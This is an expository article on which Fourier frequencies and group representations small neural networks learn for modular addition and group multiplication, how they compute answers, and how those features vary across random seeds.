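# Which Fourier frequencies and group representations networks learn on algorithmic tasks, and how they vary with the random seed

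## The tasks, the mathematics and the universality question

To study how neural networks calculate, researchers often train small ones on arithmetic with exact rules. The two best-studied tasks are addition modulo n, in which numbers wrap round after n − 1 like hours on a clock, and its generalisation, multiplication in a finite group. Networks that master these tasks tend to represent their inputs as waves of a few frequencies or, for other groups, as matrices that serve the same purpose. Which frequencies or matrices a network learns can change with the random seed of the training run, even if everything else stays the same. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights, because an explanation of one network is more useful if it also applies to others.

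### A table with missing entries

The table for addition modulo 7 has rows and columns numbered 0 to 6, and the entry in row a and column b is the remainder of a + b after division by 7. Row 5, column 4, for example, holds a 2. An experimenter trains a network on some of the 49 entries and tests whether it can fill in the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare this to solving a Sudoku. Any operation that takes two of n symbols and returns one of the same n symbols has an n × n table of this kind.

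The network receives the symbols only as labels, with nothing to mark 5 as the successor of 4, so it has to learn any structure among the numbers from the operation's table. Two operations are therefore the same task if renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. For example, Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the non-zero remainders modulo a prime p is equivalent to addition modulo p − 1. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before they repeat, so each non-zero remainder has an exponent between 0 and 5, and multiplying two remainders adds their exponents modulo 6.

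The share of the table used for training varies between experiments. In their main experiment, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used 40% of a 120 × 120 table. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks trained on every pair, which leaves none for testing generalisation, so these experiments can only examine which features form.

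The networks are tiny. Each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list of n numbers with a 1 in the symbol's own place and 0 everywhere else. An embedding matrix converts this into a list of learned numbers, a hidden layer of neurons combines the two inputs, and an unembedding matrix converts the neurons' outputs into n logits, one score for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's answer. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. After multiplying together the matrices that have no ReLU between them, one can write the logit for answer c, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) does up to a scale factor, as

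logit(c) = Σⱼ Wⱼ(c) · max(0, Uⱼ(a) + Vⱼ(b)),

where the sum runs over the neurons j. Uⱼ, Vⱼ and Wⱼ are lookup tables with one number for each of the n symbols. Everything the network has learned sits in these tables, and the mathematics further on is a way of describing them.

Chughtai and colleagues used 128 hidden neurons in this design. The other common choice is a one-block transformer, which puts an attention layer (which moves information between positions in a sequence) before a similar hidden layer. Its input is the sequence "a b =", and the logits come from the position of the equals sign. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons.

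Training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from an integer called the seed. The same seed, program and settings produce the same weights again. The choice of integer is arbitrary; *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses 1337, 1338 and 1339. In many studies the split of the table is random too. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, drew a new training set at the start of each run. If the starting weights and the split both change from run to run, a difference between two trained networks could come from either, and finding out which requires an experiment that varies them one at a time. The order of the training examples could also introduce randomness, but Nanda, Chughtai and Stander all trained their networks on the whole training set at every step, so order had no effect in their experiments.

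Networks on these tasks often show grokking: they fit the training examples early and generalise to unseen inputs only much later. In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within a thousand steps, but it took nearly a million to reach similar accuracy on the other half. Nanda and colleagues explain the delay in their own networks through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network first memorises the training examples, then gradually forms a general method. Because the general method needs smaller weights, weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers. With enough training data the delay disappears, so networks can learn these tasks without grokking. Most comparisons between seeds are of networks that have already generalised.

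### Frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a table of n numbers as a sum of waves. For a table f with entries f(0), …, f(n − 1), it is

f̂(k) = Σₜ f(t) · e^(−2πikt/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

where e^(iθ) stands for the point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1. The size of f̂(k) measures how much of frequency k the table contains.

For n = 7, frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/7, so each step from t to t + 1 covers k sevenths of a turn. With k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order around the circle. With k = 2 the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and with k = 3 it is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, because, for example, four sevenths of a turn forwards is the same as three sevenths backwards. Frequency 0 puts every number at the same point and accounts for the table's average. Any table of seven real numbers can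 therefore be written as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of three frequencies, which gives seven coefficients for seven entries. For n = 113, the same count gives 56 distinct nonzero frequencies.

If a neuron's table Uⱼ is cos(2π · 2t/7), its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at k = 2 and its mirror image k = 5. The few frequencies that a trained network's tables use in this way are called its key frequencies.

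Circles suit modular addition because adding numbers adds their angles, and angles wrap around after a full turn. With modulus 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at 5/7 of a turn and 4 is at 4/7. Their sum, 9/7, is the same point as 2/7, which matches 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The circles for k = 2 and k = 3 work just as well, so a network can use any of them. Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric method a trained network uses to turn such angles into an answer.

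### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two of its elements into a third. It has an identity element that changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ, with identity 0. The general task is to predict c = ab from a and b, where ab follows the group theory convention of writing the operation as multiplication even when it is addition.

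A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In C₆, the even numbers {0, 2, 4} form a subgroup, since sums of even numbers stay even modulo 6, and {0, 3} is another. Shifting a subgroup by a fixed element gives a coset. The cosets of {0, 2, 4} are {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, and the cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A subgroup's cosets all have the same size, and each element of the group is in exactly one of them, so the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group. Since 7 is prime, C₇ has no subgroups except {0} and C₇ itself.

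Cosets and frequencies are related. On C₆, frequency 2 moves a third of a turn per step, so it puts 0 and 3 at one point, 1 and 4 at a second, and 2 and 5 at a third. The wave is therefore constant on each coset of {0, 3}. Frequency 3 moves half a turn per step, so it only distinguishes even numbers from odd ones.

In C₆ and C₇ the order of the inputs makes no difference. The smallest group where order matters is S₃, which consists of the six ways of rearranging three objects. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB. S₃ is also the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, where the three swaps are reflections and the other three elements are rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

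When the order of multiplication matters, a subgroup's left and right cosets can differ. Let s be the swap of the first two places, t the swap of the last two, and e the identity. Multiplying the subgroup {e, s} by t on the left gives the left coset {t, ts}, and multiplying it by t on the right gives the right coset {t, st}. These differ because ts and st differ. For the subgroup of rotations, the left and right cosets coincide, and the only coset besides the subgroup itself is the set of three reflections. Much of the work on groups other than Cₙ uses S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects.

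### Representations and characters

A representation ρ assigns an invertible square matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the elements (ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)). For example, one representation of S₃ assigns each rearrangement the 3 × 3 matrix that shuffles the coordinates (x, y, z) accordingly. Every shuffle fixes the vector (1, 1, 1) and maps the plane x + y + z = 0 to itself, so in a suitable basis the representation splits into a 1 × 1 block and a 2 × 2 block. The 2 × 2 part consists of the rotations and reflections of a triangle in its plane. It cannot split further, because a turn of 120 degrees leaves no line through the centre in place. Representations that cannot split are called irreducible representations, or irreps.

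S₃ has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1, the sign irrep sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1, and the third sends each element to the 2 × 2 matrix of the corresponding symmetry of the triangle. Over the complex numbers, the squares of the irreps' dimensions always add up to the size of the group, which for S₃ is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. S₅ has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares add up to 120.

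The irreps of a cyclic group are its frequencies. Over the complex numbers, the irrep for frequency k maps element t to the single number e^(2πikt/n). Since the weights of these networks are real, most papers combine k and n − k into one 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πkt/n. Every finite group also has a Fourier transform, which Stander and colleagues write as f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g)ρ(g), where the sum is over all elements g. It gives one matrix per irrep, so a neuron's lookup table on S₅ splits into seven parts, just as a table on C₇ splits into a constant and three frequencies.

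The character of a representation, written χ, is the trace of its matrices, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. These are the characters for S₃:

| Irrep | Identity | Each other rotation | Each reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

For frequency k on a cyclic group, the character of the 2 × 2 representation is 2cos(2πkt/n). The character of every representation takes its largest value at the identity. This is because some power of each element of a finite group is the identity, so the eigenvalues of the element's matrix all have absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of these d eigenvalues, where d is the dimension, and it can equal d only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case the matrix is the identity matrix.

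So χ(abc⁻¹), used as a score for the answer c, is highest when c = ab. This fact is the basis of Chughtai and colleagues' proposal that networks multiply representation matrices. Some irreps make better scores than others. The sign character is 1 at all three rotations, so on its own it can only narrow the answer to a coset of three elements. The 2 × 2 irrep is faithful, meaning that it gives every element a different matrix, and its character identifies the single right answer.

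### The universality hypothesis

Before the work on groups, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether image classifiers trained from different random starting weights learn the same features. They compared the networks by pairing neurons whose activity was most alike. Their definition of convergent learning included both single features that match one to one and groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces without matching individually. The same distinction applies to modular addition, where two networks can learn the same frequency while their neurons' activity peaks at different numbers.

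*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, the third of which is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activity, often just one neuron, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model, but if it were mostly false, they would do better to concentrate on a few models that matter to society. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They also saw a problem with using correlations as evidence, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could be active on much the same images and still be different features.

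Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that networks share common principles but implement them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. For addition modulo 113, the strong form predicts that changing the seed leaves the key frequencies unchanged, while the weak form requires only that every network use frequencies in the same general way, whichever ones it learns.

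Nobody can list in advance all the features an image classifier might learn, so researchers have to compare two classifiers using similarity scores, which can confuse correlated features such as fur and dogs. Group tasks remove much of this difficulty because the possible features form a known, finite list: 56 frequencies for C₁₁₃ and six non-trivial irreps for S₅. Researchers can check each network against the list and then compare the results. They can also calculate how much overlap to expect by chance. For example, two sets of five frequencies drawn at random from the 56 share fewer than one on average. The input space is also small enough to test every pair of group elements.

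The advantage is limited because researchers have to choose the list of possible features. Chughtai and colleagues used the irreps. Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture on S₅ and S₆ but described the features through subgroups and their cosets. S₅ has seven irreps and 156 subgroups. A table that is constant on cosets also has a Fourier transform, often concentrated on few irreps, so both descriptions can fit the same weights but lead to different conclusions about whether two networks have learned the same thing.

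## How a network adds modulo n with a few frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer uses a method they call Fourier multiplication. It handles each key frequency separately, then adds up the results. For a key frequency k, where one step is an angle of ω = 2πk/n, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The embedding matrix converts a into the pair cos(ωa), sin(ωa), and b into the pair cos(ωb), sin(ωb).
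2. The attention layer and the hidden neurons combine the two pairs into cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc).

Multiplying a function of a by a function of b is the hard part, because a network without ReLUs or attention could only add the two. Computing the scores is easier, because for each candidate c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants that the network can store as weights. The score has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when c equals a + b modulo n, and if n is prime every other candidate scores less.

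Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with frequency 1. The number 5 becomes the pair (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the same kind of sum gives 0.97 for the sine. The pair (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 sits on the circle. These are the scores of all seven candidates, with frequency 2 added below:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
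|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone is enough to get the right answer, 2, but the answers 1 and 3 come close because they are next to 2 on its circle. On the circle for frequency 2, the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. Because the closest wrong answers differ between the two frequencies, adding their scores raises the margin from 0.38 to 1.60. With frequency 3 as well, the right answer scores 3 and all the others score −0.5.

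With a larger modulus, a single frequency separates the right answer from the closest wrong one by a much smaller margin. Modulo 113, a candidate 8 places from the right answer scores 0.998 on frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990. A candidate 16 places away scores above 0.96 on both frequencies, but about −0.65 on frequency 52. According to Nanda and colleagues, this is why networks add several frequencies together.

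### The transformer modulo 113

The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), plus a sixth in its embedding that the later layers hardly used. The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at the five key frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% by size. These weights combine the neurons' activity into quantities that match cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits.

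The network could contain these waves and still rely on something else, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the calculation and measuring the test loss, a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give about 4.7. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten cosine and sine directions for those frequencies from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. So the rest of the network provided no backup method and added slightly harmful noise.

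They then repeated the analysis on four more seeds with the same set-up:

| Run | Key frequencies | Test loss (× 10⁻⁷) | Test loss with only key frequencies (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 | 0.57 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 | 0.55 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 | 0.60 |

Removing the key frequencies from the four additional networks raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11. All five runs therefore depend on the same method, with different frequencies. Only 31, 42 and 52 occur twice, and no frequency occurs three times. If each run had picked its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect about 2.8 matches among the ten pairs of runs, and there are three. Five runs are too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies, but they are enough to refute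 strong universality for the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also tried moduli of 53 and 109, two-layer transformers, and training sets of 40% to 90% of the table. All their networks that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the method, but the fit varied. In one run on 80% of the table, which had two key frequencies, cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had five to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

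### How neurons multiply

In the main transformer, two of the four attention heads did part of the multiplication, each for a single frequency. The hidden neurons were specialised too. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. It was still unclear how ReLU neurons, which never multiply their inputs together, can help to produce a product of cosines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the hidden layer as the last black box in these models.

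An explicit answer already existed for a simpler network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, removed the attention layer and replaced ReLU with squaring, then wrote down weights that solve the task. In the notation of lookup tables, each neuron has

U(a) = cos(ωa + φ₁), V(b) = cos(ωb + φ₂), W(c) = cos(ωc + φ₃),

where the phases φ shift the waves along. All three waves have the same frequency, and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Apart from this condition the phases are random. Squaring U(a) + V(b) creates the product 2U(a)V(b), which contains cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), and the output phase then cancels the shift. The other terms keep a random phase, so they largely average out over many neurons.

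Gromov found that training leads to weights similar to the formula's. In networks trained with plain gradient descent, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, and more tightly with AdamW, the optimiser Nanda and colleagues had used. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed, probably because training can adjust the phases so that the errors cancel better than they would with random phases. Yip and colleagues objected that weights can be close to single waves without the network carrying out Gromov's calculation.

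He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined how the neurons work together. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23, using the same lookup table for both inputs. After training, each neuron had

U(t) = V(t) = α cos(ωt + φ) and W(t) = β cos(ωt + 2φ).

The output phase is twice the input phase, which is Gromov's condition with φ₁ = φ₂. Each neuron has one frequency, which depends on its starting weights. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sizes α and β are each nearly constant across the network's neurons.

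The even spread is what removes the errors. To see how, replace ReLU with squaring and set α = β = 1. The neuron's activity is then

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² = 2cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)].

Multiplying by the output weight cos(ωc + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to the logit for c:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

In the square brackets, cos(ω(a + b − c)) is the score that the method calls for, and it is the same for every neuron of this frequency. The other two terms are errors, which depend on the neuron's phase through 2φ and 4φ. If the phases in the group satisfy Σe^(2iφ) = 0 and Σe^(4iφ) = 0, the errors add up to zero, and N neurons together contribute

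N · cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Three neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees already meet both conditions. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, they contribute:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0° | 1.26 | 0.79 | −0.28 | −1.14 | −1.14 | −0.28 | 0.79 |
| Phase 120° | −1.59 | 1.16 | 3.03 | 2.62 | 0.24 | −2.33 | −3.14 |
| Phase 240° | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
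| Sum | −0.54 | 1.52 | 2.43 | 1.52 | −0.54 | −2.19 | −2.19 |

On their own, the neurons would produce the answers 0, 2 and 5. Added together, their scores are 2.43 times the frequency 1 scores calculated earlier.

One flaw survives the summation. The factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) does not depend on φ, so no arrangement of phases can remove it. For some input pairs it is close to zero, and the frequency then says almost nothing about the answer, though other frequencies usually can. (Some networks avoid this factor, which is the difference between the so-called Clock and Pizza algorithms.) He and colleagues worked out its effect when a network uses all the frequencies equally, as theirs did. Expanding the factor turns each frequency's contribution into

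½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b − c)),

up to scale. Summed over all frequencies, this gives a high peak at a + b and peaks half as high, measured from the background, at 2a and 2b. In an online walk-through of the paper, He and colleagues calculate 3 + 7 modulo 23 as an example. The right answer, 10, gets a logit of 10.5, the numbers 6 and 14 get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. Larger weights multiply all of these gaps, so the probability of the right answer can come as close to 1 as desired.

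### From squaring to ReLU

The networks in these experiments mostly use ReLU, and the argument carries over because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. With evenly spread phases, the contributions from x/2 cancel across the neurons. This leaves the |x|/2 term, which, like x², is the same for x and −x. He et al. tested this by swapping the activation function of a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ, but dropped to about 4%, chance level for 23 answers, with x or x³, which have no symmetric part.

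For ReLU there is also an exact formula. Yip and colleagues studied transformers modulo 59 whose attention was fixed, so that the hidden layer had to do all the multiplication. They showed that

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs once around the circle of phases. A network has only finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum, in the way that one estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. In their main model, the output phases at frequency 12 were almost exactly twice the input phases (R² > 0.99). The gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as irregular as points scattered at random. The cancellation in a ReLU network is therefore approximate. Yip and colleagues used the integral to prove limits on the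 hidden layer's error without running every input, which partly answers their own objection to Gromov, and they confirmed their findings on another 150 transformers.

More neurons make the approximation better. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a ReLU network with random input phases and the matching output phases gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof works for any choice of nonzero frequencies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how many neurons this takes modulo 97, using cosine weights set by a formula, with frequencies spread over the whole range. With 128 neurons, accuracy was 99.97% with a squaring activation and 75% with ReLU. With 512 neurons, ReLU reached 99.99%.

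### What recurs in every run

Swaroop also trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons from 15 seeds, giving each neuron separate tables for a and b. Most neurons had tables with one dominant frequency. In all 15 runs, each of these neurons had the same frequency in its two input tables and its output table, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the input phases (correlation 0.9986). Switching off the remaining neurons changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* describes the same frequency and phase pattern for a generalised form of modular addition.

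The shape of the waves varies more. Swaroop's input tables were nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of smooth cosines. He and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in their ReLU networks, where small amounts of 3k and 5k appeared beside a neuron's main frequency k. A square wave is a cosine plus larger amounts of such odd multiples. The phase rule holds whatever the shape, even in networks that never generalise. Swaroop trained some networks with 30% of the labels wrong, and they got 0.4% of the unseen pairs right. When he replaced their tables with ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%.

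These regularities apply to networks with many neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a ReLU neuron trained alone on the whole addition table, without weight decay, does not always settle on one frequency. It can instead output zero for every input or memorise a single entry.

Networks with different architectures concentrate on a few frequencies, but to different degrees. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the Fourier energy in a transformer's embedding and about 75% in two networks without attention. Those two networks had frequencies 6 and 21 in common, but neither shared any of its five with the transformer.

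*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting weights by keeping the training split fixed, for addition modulo 31. Across five seeds, the logits of different networks had a correlation of only 0.446. The part of the logits that cosines of a + b − c could not explain was even less correlated, at 0.235, so there is little sign of a second method that all the networks share. The low correlation between logits is still compatible with a common method. Cosine scores for two different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full table, so two networks can both add correctly by Fourier multiplication while their logits share only the position of the highest entry.

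## Why different frequencies are interchangeable, and when they are not

For a prime modulus, any one frequency is as good as any other. The network receives the numbers only as labels, and for any two frequencies, some relabeling turns one into the other while leaving the addition table unchanged. Each frequency should therefore appear equally often over many seeds. We can conclude much less from this reasoning about combinations of frequencies, composite moduli, and groups such as S₅.

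### Relabelling the numbers

If p is prime and u is a whole number from 1 to p − 1, we can rename every number x as ux modulo p without giving two numbers the same name. Every correct sum stays correct because ua + ub = u(a + b). Modulo 7 with u = 3, the numbers 0 to 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, and the sum 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6.

We can do something similar to a trained network by giving each number x the weights that used to belong to ux. The lookup table U(x) becomes U(ux), and V and W change in the same way. For inputs a and b, the new network computes what the old one computed for ua and ub. The old network had its highest logit at u(a + b), so the new one has it at a + b. Both networks contain the same weights in different rows, so weight decay penalises them equally. They also have the same accuracy and loss over the full table.

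However, their frequencies differ. Replacing x with ux turns the wave cos(2πkx/p) into cos(2πk·ux/p), which has frequency uk. Since p is prime, some u turns any nonzero frequency into any other. For example, multiplying the key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) by 8 gives 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, counting k and p − k as the same frequency. A network with those five frequencies can add just as accurately.

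*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of relabelling to compare neurons. Each neuron gets the multiplier that brings its frequency to 1. Modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 14 needs the multiplier 38, because 14 × 38 is one more than a multiple of 59. The values in that neuron's table, read in steps of 38 (0, 38, 17, 55 and so on), trace a single slow wave. After relabelling, neurons from a network without attention and from two kinds of transformer looked much the same.

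### From one network to many seeds

That comparison is between networks that have finished training. The following argument, which is not theirs, extends the relabelling to the whole training run.

Suppose a run ends with a set S of key frequencies. A relabelled second run starts from the rearranged weights, and its training set contains the pair (a, b) exactly when the first run's contains (ua, ub). Gradient descent, Adam and weight decay all apply the same rule to every weight in a table, whichever number the weight belongs to. So after every step the second network is still a relabelled copy of the first, and it ends with the frequencies in S multiplied by u. If the second run was as likely to occur as the first, the two sets of frequencies are equally likely outcomes. Since multiplying by some u turns any frequency into any other, all of them then have the same chance of becoming key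 frequencies. The five runs of Nanda and colleagues had four key frequencies on average, which would give each of the 56 frequencies a chance of about 7% per run.

The two runs are equally likely only if every number's starting weights come from the same distribution, as is standard practice. The training set must also be either the whole table or a random sample in which all selections of the same size are equally likely. Stander and colleagues, for instance, sampled theirs uniformly. Reusing one split for all seeds, as in the experiment modulo 31 described earlier, does not meet this condition. That split might make some frequencies more likely than others, and the chances are then equal only on average over many splits. The argument also relies on the one-hot inputs because they give the numbers no order that relabelling could destroy.

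The symmetry of the addition table does not predict which frequencies a single run will learn. A network can have that full symmetry only if it uses all the frequencies equally, as the networks of He and colleagues did. A network that uses four or five frequencies differs from most of its relabelled copies, and only the random choices in its training run can have determined which version the run produced.

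McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention from 100,000 seeds modulo 89, which is prime and has 44 frequencies. Each frequency appeared in about 10,000 runs, with no visible preference. Chance alone would make such counts vary by about 1%, so even a mild preference should have been visible. They also counted frequencies modulo 59, using 500 seeds for each of three architectures, and mention no preferred frequencies. That test is less sensitive. If each network had four of the 29 frequencies, each frequency would typically appear in 69 of an architecture's 500 runs, give or take 8, so the counts would be uneven even under perfect symmetry.

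They also found a uniform histogram for 91 = 7 × 13, and took the agreement between a prime and a composite modulus as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing in both cases. But the symmetry guarantees a uniform histogram for 89 whatever algorithm the networks learn, and does not guarantee one for 91, so only the result for 91 is informative about the networks.

### Combinations that relabelling does not connect

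The symmetry makes all single frequencies equally likely, but it does not guarantee the same for sets of frequencies. With p = 113, there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. The multipliers u and −u have the same effect on frequencies, so there are 56 different relabellings. Only the trivial one maps a set of five to itself. Any other would have to move the five frequencies in cycles of equal length, and therefore in a single cycle of five, which is impossible because 5 does not divide 56. Each set therefore belongs to a class of exactly 56, and there are 3,819,816 / 56 = 68,211 classes. All sets in a class are equally likely, but the symmetry does not determine whether sets in different classes are.

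Some classes separate the right answer from the wrong ones much better than others. If every frequency has the same weight, the set 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 gives the right answer a score of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59, a margin of 2.41. For the frequencies 1 to 5, the margin is only 0.085, because the neighbours of the right answer are close to it on all five circles. Spreading the frequencies out does not necessarily increase the margin. The set 14, 28, 42, 43 and 56 also has a margin of 0.085, because it is the set 1 to 5 multiplied by 14. Its highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 places away from the right answer.

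A smaller modulus shows where the difference comes from. Modulo 11 there are five frequencies and ten pairs, which fall into two classes:

| Pairs of frequencies | Margin with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 5 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 5 | 1.30 |

In every pair in the first row, one frequency is double the other (for example, twice 4 is 8, which is the same frequency as 3). A wrong answer one step from the right one on the circle for k is two steps away on the circle for 2k, so it gets a fairly high score from both.

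Trained networks seem to avoid pairs in which one frequency is double the other. In the runs modulo 91, networks with frequency 2 were less likely than others to have 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues' explanation is that related frequencies raise the logits of the same wrong answers, which increases the loss. The histogram of individual frequencies is still flat, because every frequency has both a double and a half that it is less likely to appear with.

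Some published lists of key frequencies give the opposite impression. Chughtai and colleagues counted a representation as key if the correlation between its character and the logits exceeded the low threshold of 0.005. By this measure, one of their networks for addition modulo 118 has twelve key frequencies. Six of them are 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and the other six are their doubles: 56, 20, 2, 24, 44 and 28. The ReLU neurons that produce a wave at one frequency probably also produce a weak one at twice that frequency. McCracken's team instead assigned frequencies to neurons, which would exclude most of these by-products.

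### Moduli with factors

If n is composite, multiplying by u is a valid relabelling only if u and n have no common factor. Otherwise two numbers would end up with the same name. Modulo 66, for example, doubling sends both 0 and 33 to 0. The permitted multipliers never change the greatest common factor of k and n, so the frequencies split into classes according to that factor. For n = 66 there are seven:

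| Greatest common factor with 66 | Frequencies | Distinct points on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | 66 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 33 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 22 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 22 | 22 | 3 |
| 33 | 33 | 2 |

Frequencies in the same row are equally likely to be learned. Frequencies in different rows are different kinds of feature. For instance, frequency 33 only separates even numbers from odd ones, so it cannot solve the task alone. In every row but the first, the wave is constant on the cosets of a subgroup.

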